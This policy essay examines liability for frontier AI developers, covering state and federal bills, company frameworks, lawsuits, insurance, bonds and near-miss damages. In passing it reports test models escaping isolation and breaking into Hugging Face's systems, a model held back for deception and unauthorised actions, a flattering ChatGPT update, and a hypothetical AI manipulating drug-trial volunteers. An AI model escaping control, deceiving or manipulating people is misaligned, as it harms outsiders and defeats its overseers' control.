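California's first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. In August 2024 its author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices even if no harm had yet occurred, a change Anthropic had requested. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

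Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law traded away liability provisions and became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum fine is only $1 million per violation. However, the industry has not blocked every liability rule in California. A law passed the same autumn stops developers and users from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

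U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed giving developers immunity in return for disclosure. Her RISE Act, *S. 2081* (2025), covers mistakes an AI system makes when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses it to serve a client, but it does not protect reckless developers. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's test results, limitations and instructions before release. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

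The bill covers only conduct from 1 December 2025 onward, so it is not retroactive. It hadn't become law by December 2026 and has the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

The disclosure conditions would give doctors more information about the systems they use. But a developer must update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new flaw, and it loses immunity if its failure to do so causes harm. Because the 30 days start only when the developer discovers the flaw, the bill encourages developers to disclose known flaws more than to look for new ones.

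SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 by State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, offered much broader protection. A frontier developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would apply even if the model helped someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. OpenAI supported the bill. According to PPC Land, this marked a shift from opposing restrictive bills to backing immunity.

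OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, that would make developers liable when a model seriously harms a child. Gabriel Weil told Munis that OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible", because the bill it defended required so little in return for near-total protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually require proof of recklessness. Experts told Munis that OpenAI's preferred bill was unlikely to pass.

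The threshold would also distort the incentive to contain an accident. A careless developer could owe damages for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $10 billion one. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $10 billion to $900 million could therefore leave the developer owing damages it would otherwise have avoided.

### Developers that accept liability

OpenAI took a different position in June 2026, when it published a blueprint for federal law. According to Khan's analysis, OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms in the blueprint, with no blanket safe harbor. But it states this only as a principle, never defines "severe risk", and leaves room for a narrower safe harbor. The blueprint is much more specific about overriding state AI laws.

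Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework, proposing that compliance with federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also proposed that federal law leave injury claims under state law in place. The framework is the clearest support for liability from a frontier developer, but it concerns existing law and does not endorse a new duty to pay for past conduct.

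In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

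Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that under the bill, outside evaluators could certify themselves and state courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

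Hashim's critique doesn't mention any immunity from damages, which would have been an obvious target. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wants to limit the government's power to stop its models than that it wants to avoid paying for harm. Anthropic had reason to want such a limit, because export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models that summer. It may also support liability partly because it expects the rule to cost its less careful rivals more. Its public statements aren't enough to tell whether it believes in the policy or sees an advantage in it.

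Most American injury claims arise under state law, so developers' liability depends heavily on the wording of any federal override. If Congress overrode state "AI laws" and courts read that phrase to include injury claims, developers would gain immunity without any clause explicitly granting it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the duty-of-care bill senators were negotiating in September would also override state AI laws, but that they had not published its text.

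### Election spending

AI political groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

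The total therefore can't count as spending against liability. The two networks were partly fighting each other, and over AI rules in general.

Their most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending nearly equaled the cost of the hypothetical campaign, but it probably did little to reduce the chance of stricter rules.

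The networks then mostly avoided close races, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the largest exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

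Gun makers had the support of millions of voters when they sought immunity. AI developers face a hostile public, so campaigning openly against liability may make it more likely. They could still benefit from lobbying quietly over the wording of bills, because few voters will read a clause about state injury claims.

### Trading protection for certified safety

Some advocates of limiting liability still want developers to reduce risk. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed protecting developers from injury claims over users' misuse of their models if the developers meet an independent safety standard.

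Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A power company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm. Ball thinks this test doesn't work for AI because people use intelligence for everything, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse in some form. Without a clear limit on liability, developers would then have to pay for much of what people do with their minds.

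Ball also doubts that courts would set good standards. Judges and juries without technical expertise would decide what counts as reasonable care, in whatever order cases happened to reach them. Victims would sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one were more to blame. Victims receive only about half of the compensation that American injury lawsuits produce, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

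Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose its protection. To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified.

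Ball's safe harbor would still leave a developer liable if its own model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke out in 2026. Ball also suggests a version in which full protection ends once property damage reaches $500 million.

Trading liability protection for certification could produce more precaution than the threat of liability alone. In the base example, the developer expects to pay about $50 million in damages. If the whole risk came from misuse and certification removed all of that liability, the developer would accept a standard that cost almost $50 million to meet. Without the trade, it would pay at most $25 million for the precaution. Under the trade, it would also know which precautions were required and wouldn't have to guess what Congress or a jury might later demand.

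However, certification is worth only as much to developers as the liability it removes. If developers had already spent $10 million to halve the chance of a retroactive rule, certification would save each of them only about $25 million, and they would reject the more demanding standard. Ball's proposal therefore works only if developers believe they could face liability, even though Ball considers liability a poor way to govern frontier development.

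It also gives a certified developer little financial reason to go beyond the standard. If the developer found a new kind of misuse that the auditors had missed, it could leave the problem alone as long as a court wouldn't call that gross negligence. Strict liability would give it a reason to act. The commission might also hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence if doing so would expose several major developers to lawsuits at once. Developers that expected this would have less to fear from choosing a lenient auditor.

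## How have frontier developers responded to legal risk so far?

Families, authors and publishers have been suing AI companies since 2023, and these cases show how developers act when they may have to pay. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI alone faced about a dozen suits blaming ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Companies often made changes within weeks of a claim. Those changes may not reflect the prospect of retroactive liability, though, because the events behind the lawsuits also brought bad press and investigations, and nearly all the suits rely on law that existed when the company acted.

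### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI is smaller than the frontier developers, but it faced these claims first. The mother of the teenager who had killed himself sued the company on 22 October 2024. Within a day it announced stricter filters for minors and a reminder for anyone who had been chatting for an hour. It had already added a pop-up that pointed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. On 9 December two Texas families sued, and three days later Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers. Three days is too short to build a model, so the Texas suit can have affected little more than the date of the announcement, but the October suit may have affected the model's development.

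The largest change took a year. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. More families had sued in mid-September, but by then the company also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and California had passed a law that let people injured by companion chatbots sue from January 2026. The day before the announcement, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Character.AI itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. It also said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it could do without them.

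Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. OpenAI said the work was already under way. The day before the suit, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety, and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry also covered OpenAI.

Chen and colleagues found that industrial companies released less toxic waste after a lawsuit against a leading rival. OpenAI, however, gave parents no comparable controls until a family sued OpenAI itself, ten months after the first Character.AI case. The company may have thought that claims about companion chatbots would not apply to a general assistant.

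Meta acted about as fast without a comparable lawsuit. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Senator Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and by 29 August Meta was retraining the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussion of suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Press coverage and a senator's investigation can therefore produce much the same response as a claim for damages, which makes it hard to attribute the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI to the lawsuits.

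### Books and news

The best evidence that legal risk changed a developer's conduct in advance comes from a lawsuit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic. The company downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, it later became less keen to train on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. The authors sued in August 2024, six months after the hire.

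By February 2024, Anthropic could see the legal risk of training on copyrighted books. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over books in the summer of 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics that October. No court had yet decided whether training a model on copyrighted books was lawful, so Anthropic was paying to reduce a liability that depended on a future ruling. This is close to the milder form of retroactive risk that judges create when they apply old law to something new.

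However, Anthropic kept the pirated files. Buying books could protect its later models but couldn't undo the earlier copying. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy them.

OpenAI's licences with publishers are harder to interpret. Authors sued it on 28 June 2023, and on 13 July it licensed part of the Associated Press's archive, but such negotiations usually take longer than two weeks. It signed a deal with the German publisher Axel Springer two weeks before the *New York Times* sued it in December 2023. In May 2024 it signed a deal with News Corp, whose *Wall Street Journal* valued the agreement at more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI also wanted current news to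 show to ChatGPT's users, and it might have paid for that without any lawsuit.

| Response | Nearest suit | Time between them | Other likely causes | Evidence that legal risk mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's model for teenagers | Texas families, December 2024 | 3 days | Work begun earlier; press | Moderate, mainly for the October suit |
| Character.AI's limit on chats with minors | New suits, September 2025 | About 6 weeks | Regulators, a new state law, a Senate bill | Moderate |
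| OpenAI's parental controls | Raine, August 2025 | 34 days | Attorneys general, regulators, press | Moderate |
| OpenAI's first news licence | Authors, June 2023 | 15 days | Demand for news in ChatGPT | Weak |
| Anthropic's purchase of books | Authors, August 2024 | Began about 6 months before | Demand for good training data | Strong |
| Anthropic's settlement | Authors, August 2024 | About a year | None needed | Certain, but it is a payment, not a precaution |

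These cases are a weak test of whether the prospect of a future statute makes developers careful. A teenager had already died, or a company had already copied the books, and the victims could already argue their claims under negligence, product liability or copyright law. The companies didn't have to guess whether Congress would act, so in the formula for the value of a precaution, the chance of adoption was close to 100% and only the chance of losing in court was in doubt. For a clause like section 501 to make a developer more careful, the developer would have to spend money on preventing a harm that hasn't happened yet, before the law has passed.

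Companies do respond to statutes once they exist, though partly with paperwork. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices match California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing severe risks and said the framework included practices beyond what the law required.

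### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more prone to deception than its predecessors (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

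This caution had a commercial cost. OpenAI gave up the launch just before its annual developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Fear of liability could explain the decision. A company that releases a model after its own tests showed that it deceived people and exceeded its instructions would struggle to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an earlier incident. In that incident, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

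But OpenAI didn't mention liability, and several other explanations fit the dates:

- In June the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it expanded its tests, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. That rating comes from the company's own safety framework.
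- On 18 August it gave the rating and the Hugging Face incident as its reasons for slowing development, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that didn't slow down just over a week before, TechSpot notes.
- The week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had paused training of its most advanced models, and the day after the announcement AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

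OpenAI's silence about liability doesn't prove much either, because a company's lawyers would probably advise it not to cite lawsuits as a reason for a safety decision. If liability did matter, the caution could be a response to ordinary negligence law rather than to a future statute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a model that writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm then escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Something similar happened at Hugging Face two years later.

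### Do developers need another reason to be careful?

Sceptics about liability say that frontier developers already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. They argue that an accident that did $1 billion of damage would be terrible for Microsoft or Meta whether or not a court made the company pay, so a new duty to pay would make developers very little more cautious, especially if Congress imposed it only after the accident. Some recent behaviour supports this view. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days because people complained.

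*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that commercial pressure mainly protects customers. Dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, but if an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger has no business to withdraw. The developer and its customers share the agent's benefits without bearing that loss. Liability makes the developer take the loss into account.

Weil also thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow. When the driver of a large car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether a smaller car would have been safer or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to examine AI developers just as narrowly, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a capable model at all. Strict liability would make the company consider that second question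 itself. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful.

Both sides can be right, but about different developers. In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose $6 billion of business in an accident would buy the $50 million precaution even without a liability rule. If it stood to lose only $1 billion of business, the precaution would be worth $10 million to it. The threat of a retroactive rule would raise that to about $35 million, still less than the precaution's price. The rule changes the decision only if the developer would lose between $2.5 billion and $5 billion of business, assuming it could afford both that loss and the liability.

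Competition can push a developer into the range where liability matters, or below it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one careless company weakens its rivals' reasons to be careful. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI similarly said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said after that year's training pause that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone could fall behind. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it also asked governments for measures "that shift incentives". These statements support the view that developers'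 existing incentives are too weak, though a company that wants rules for its rivals has a reason to make such statements.

The supporters disagree about what happens when nobody knows how large the risk is. Weil considers this uncertainty the best argument for liability, because lawmakers don't have to agree on the danger in advance and a company pays only for the harm that occurs. But a company acts on its own estimate of the danger, so liability would restrain it less the more it underestimates the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the situation to an auction in which the most overoptimistic bidder wins, since the developer that most underestimates the risk will be the most eager to release a model. If the developer in the example believed that the chance of an accident was 0.2% instead of 2%, and that the precaution would halve it, the threat of liability would make the precaution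 worth only $2.5 million to it.

Unlike market pressure, a lawsuit can also give outsiders access to a company's records, because claimants can demand them. An accident that might otherwise have ended with a short public statement could then lead to a full investigation. This would raise the chance that the developer has to pay and help other developers avoid the same mistake.

### How added liability can reduce safety spending

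*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) sets out a mathematical model in which several competing businesses buy access to a developer's AI. The businesses could be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they decide how much to sell.

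For each unit an agency sells, its cost before the access fee is:

**Cost = a + b ÷ N^β**

N is the developer's and the agency's safety training combined. The first term, a, contains ordinary production costs and the cost of mistakes that no amount of training can prevent. The second term is the cost of mistakes that more training can prevent, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as N increases.

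In the basic version, the developer pays nothing when the chatbot makes a mistake. It still invests in safety, because a safer chatbot saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it. But the developer keeps only part of that saving after bargaining, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies tend to invest too much by the same measure, because each wants lower costs than its rivals.

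Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. Its new costs also have a part that training can't reduce, a_p, and a part that training can, b_p. Investment in safety now rises or falls with this product:

**(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p)**

The 1 is the most any customer would pay for a unit, and w is the cost of running the model. The first bracket therefore measures how profitable the business can be, and the second measures the gain from preventing mistakes. New liability raises the second but lowers the first, and a less profitable business sells less and has less reason to invest.

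The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They assume that β is 1 and that the agencies do some of the training. Under these assumptions, total safety training grows with the square root of the product.

| | First bracket | Second bracket | Product | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new liability | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | – |
| New liability, mostly for preventable harm | 0.495 | 0.030 | 0.0149 | Up 22% |
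| New liability, mostly for unpreventable harm | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.0088 | Down 6% |

In the last row, the developer's liability includes 0.1 per unit that no training can remove, which is a fifth of the original margin. With the same small preventable part, safety training would fall only if the unpreventable part exceeded about 9% of that margin. A modest rule aimed at preventable harm should therefore raise investment in safety training.

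In Tsoy's model, a retroactive charge for harm done by an old model would leave safety spending unchanged unless it drove the developer out of business, because the charge doesn't depend on what the developer sells or how well it trains its models now. An expected charge for harm done by today's model would depend on both, so it could change safety spending. The developer would weight that charge by the chance that Congress adopts it.

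Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees. The developer charges more to cover its new risk, and everybody invests as before. This fits Weil's emphasis on third parties, because liability adds an incentive mainly when it covers a loss that neither the developer nor its customers currently bear.

The model is less useful for the largest dangers. Tsoy limits it to everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the AI doesn't let one business drive out the others. In the model, adding rival developers lowers the fees but leaves investment unchanged. This seems to contradict the worry about a race, but the model omits the reward for releasing first that makes delay expensive for OpenAI.

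### What data would settle the matter

The most useful figures would be how much money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety every quarter, using a consistent definition of safety work. Researchers could then check whether these amounts rise when liability becomes more likely. They would need events that change the likelihood of liability without coinciding with an accident. Late September 2026 is nearly useless because the incidents, the White House meeting, Hawley's hearing and the Astra decision all happened at about the same time. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is a better candidate, since no disaster prompted it. The lapse of the AI LEAD Act in January 2027 will be less useful because everybody expects it.

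Release dates are easier to observe than budgets, but there are too few of them. If the time between finishing a model and releasing it typically varies by 30 days either way, researchers would need about 140 releases before the event and 140 after it to have a good chance of detecting a ten-day change. They could detect a full month's delay with about 16 on each side, but several developers would still need a year or more to produce that many, and other things would have changed by then.

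Comparing developers could help show whether liability affects their behavior. If it does, a bill that covers harm from downloaded weights should affect companies that publish weights more than those that don't, and a bill about hacking should lead to more safety work on hacking than on medical advice. Share prices could show whether investors expect a bill to cost a company money, but not whether the company has become more careful.

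Internal documents showing why a developer acted would be stronger evidence than any of these dates. Alsup's ruling gives a company's private reason for changing course, and the DuPont papers give DuPont's reason for continuing to pollute. No memo showing that a frontier developer postponed a release because of section 501 had become public by December 2026.

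## Which designs would reward care and block avoidance?

A developer could ignore the threat of section 501 because it doubts that Congress will pass the clause, has too little money to pay, or has moved its assets or its riskiest work elsewhere. Economists, lawyers and campaigners have proposed remedies for each of these problems, and governments have tried some of them on oil wells, banks and nuclear reactors.

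### Announcing the date

Congress could pass a short statute warning developers that any later liability law will cover their conduct from a stated date. It could set the liability standard and the damages later. A developer that released a model after that date would know about the possible liability when it decided how long to test. Because the warning would come while developers could still take precautions, it could influence their conduct in a way that a surprise law can't. It would give every developer a reason to raise its estimate of the chance that Congress will adopt a liability law.

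Legislatures are better placed than courts to give this warning. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil points out that a statute can make strict liability clear well before the first large accident, while judges can only decide the cases that reach them. If AI improves very quickly, the first lawsuits may end too late to make anyone more careful.

If Congress announced in January that liability would cover conduct from July onward, developers would have six months to release models under the old rule. The European Union's new product liability rules leave such a gap, since developers have known the start date for about two years. The British government avoided such a gap in 2004 by using the day of its announcement as the cutoff. Congress could also treat keeping an old model online as new conduct, so that a developer that runs the model on its own servers could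 not avoid the new rule by releasing it early.

The main objection to a notice statute is that its warning doesn't bind a later Congress. If Congress didn't follow through, developers would take the next warning less seriously. A notice statute is still more credible than a bill, because both chambers would have voted for it.

### Credit for documented care

Congress could also promise lower damages to developers that can document their precautions. In the base example, the developer expects to pay about $50 million in damages without the $50 million precaution and $25 million with it. A 40% discount for documented care would cut the $25 million to $15 million.

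| What Congress does | Value of the $50 million precaution to the developer |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | $25 million |
| Offers a 40% discount | $35 million |
| Gives notice that raises the chance of adoption from 50% to 90% | $45 million |
| Does both | $63 million |

Neither measure is enough alone, but together they make the precaution worth buying.

Under the discount, victims would receive less, and a developer that had earned it would gain 40% less from any further precaution. A developer could also save about $20 million by producing convincing paperwork without making its model any safer, so the discount should depend on steps that outsiders can check. Common standards for safety documentation, which *Catastrophic Liability* proposes, would make checking easier.

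A modest discount would not persuade a company to look for harm it may already have done. In the earlier example of the unread logs, the developer expected to pay $10 million if it left them alone and $60 million if it investigated, so the discount would have to exceed 83% to make investigating cheaper. Congress could instead halve the damages for companies that investigate and report, and triple them for companies that don't. The developer would then expect to pay $30 million either way.

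The Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar approach to fines since 1995. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, the agency normally waives the punitive part of the fine but still recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Waiving part of a fine is easier than discounting damages, because the agency gives up its own money rather than the victims'.

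### Bonds for oil wells

A discount or an earlier date has little effect on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Governments can require such a company to arrange the money in advance by buying insurance or posting a bond, which is a guarantee from a bank or insurer to pay a fixed sum if the company doesn't meet its obligations.

Texas did this with oil and gas producers. Many small producers had gone out of business without plugging their wells, and unplugged wells can pollute groundwater. A 2001 law required all producers to post bonds when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigns the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose a later deadline. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this timetable to measure the law's effects. The figures below come from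 its online appendix.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry that year | Up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease among producers that left | Down 65% (76% for the smallest 80%) |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% (33% for the smallest 80%) |
| Well blowouts per drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

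That year, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the market, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers set prices partly by a producer's safety record, and that the small producers with the worst records left. Larger producers with better records took over most of the lost production.

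This is some of the best evidence that making companies able to pay also makes an industry safer. The blowout figures are the least certain part, because they use statewide totals that don't show which producers improved. Boomhower found that most of the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were procedural.

Boomhower measured the fall in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, about nine months before any producer needed a bond. Producers had a reason to improve before the rule took effect, since insurers would look at their records, but averages over several years can't show whether they did.

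The bonds were too small to solve the whole problem. A producer with 99 wells needed a bond of only $50,000, or about $500 a well, while plugging a single well can cost tens of thousands of dollars. In January 2026 Texas still had more than 11,000 unplugged abandoned wells, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). One company, Heritage Standard, went bankrupt in 2010 after the state ordered it to clean up polluted groundwater. It left six wells for the state to plug, and the cleanup is still going on.

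A bond rule for AI would probably drive out some small developers, including companies that publish their model weights, and move their business to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Texas, this kind of shift made the industry safer because the larger firms had better records. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers also have better records, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026.

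### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurers to achieve this mainly for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because the insurer has a lot to lose and the developer's customers have little reason to demand more safety.

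Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many AI businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price and wait for claims to learn how large the risk was. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own, so no outsider would examine their work.

The law Trout prefers would cover only a few frontier developers but require each to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. It would ban single-owner captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, but Trout expects few offers far above $500 million. Trout therefore suggests that developers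 set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that the government threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if they don't. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about Anthropic's daily revenue.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price would also give the public an estimate of the danger.

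Insurance rewards care only if the premium falls when the company becomes safer. Michigan had a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks fell by more than 20% when the state closed the fund and left station owners to buy private insurance priced by risk.

Pricing AI risk would be much harder. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued that cyber insurers struggle to tell careful companies from careless ones, and that AI insurers would too. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards as a condition of coverage and charge larger businesses more. But a premium based only on size, like a levy on revenue, would give a developer no reason to test more.

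Insurance premiums may not reflect the prospect of retroactive liability. Since the asbestos cases, many insurers have sold claims-made policies, which cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. An insurer that sold a one-year policy in 2026 would owe nothing if Congress passed a retroactive statute in 2028 and the hospital sued in 2029, so it would have no reason to charge more in 2026 for an untested model. For premiums to reflect the possible statute now, a mandate would have to require policies that cover harm done during the year, whenever the claim arrives. Insurers would charge much more for those policies or refuse to sell them.

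### Charging for near misses

No bond or insurance policy could cover a pandemic or human extinction. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for these risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. A more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. The court would therefore award the victims compensation for their losses, plus punitive damages for the larger danger the company created.

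The size of the award depends on how many smaller accidents give warning of each disaster. If there were 1,000 such warnings for each disaster as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic, at $16 trillion, a court would have to add $16 billion to each award to make the developer account for the whole risk. If there were only ten, it would have to add $1.6 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth in November 2026. Weil accepts that the method fails when warnings are rare.

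Current law makes these awards nearly impossible. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have no precedent for basing the amount on harm that didn't happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's losses would be constitutional. If the drug trial did $10 million of harm, a $16 billion award would be 1,600 times as large. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow these awards, but the constitutional limit would apply even if a statute authorized them.

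The proposal could also lead developers to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A developer might train its model not to manipulate drug-trial volunteers without removing its tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore limit high punitive damages to cases where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely. Judges would need good technical evidence to identify those cases, and a developer would still have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

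### Liability for owners and partners

A company can avoid all of these rules by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law also holds the subsidiary's owners liable. From the 1860s to the 1930s, American law imposed double liability on shareholders in national banks and many state banks. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe depositors up to the face value of their shares.

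Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs compared about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders could be made to pay more than they had invested. But Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi found no sign that double liability had made banks in New York and New Jersey safer before the Depression. One possible reason is that depositors who felt protected watched their banks less closely.

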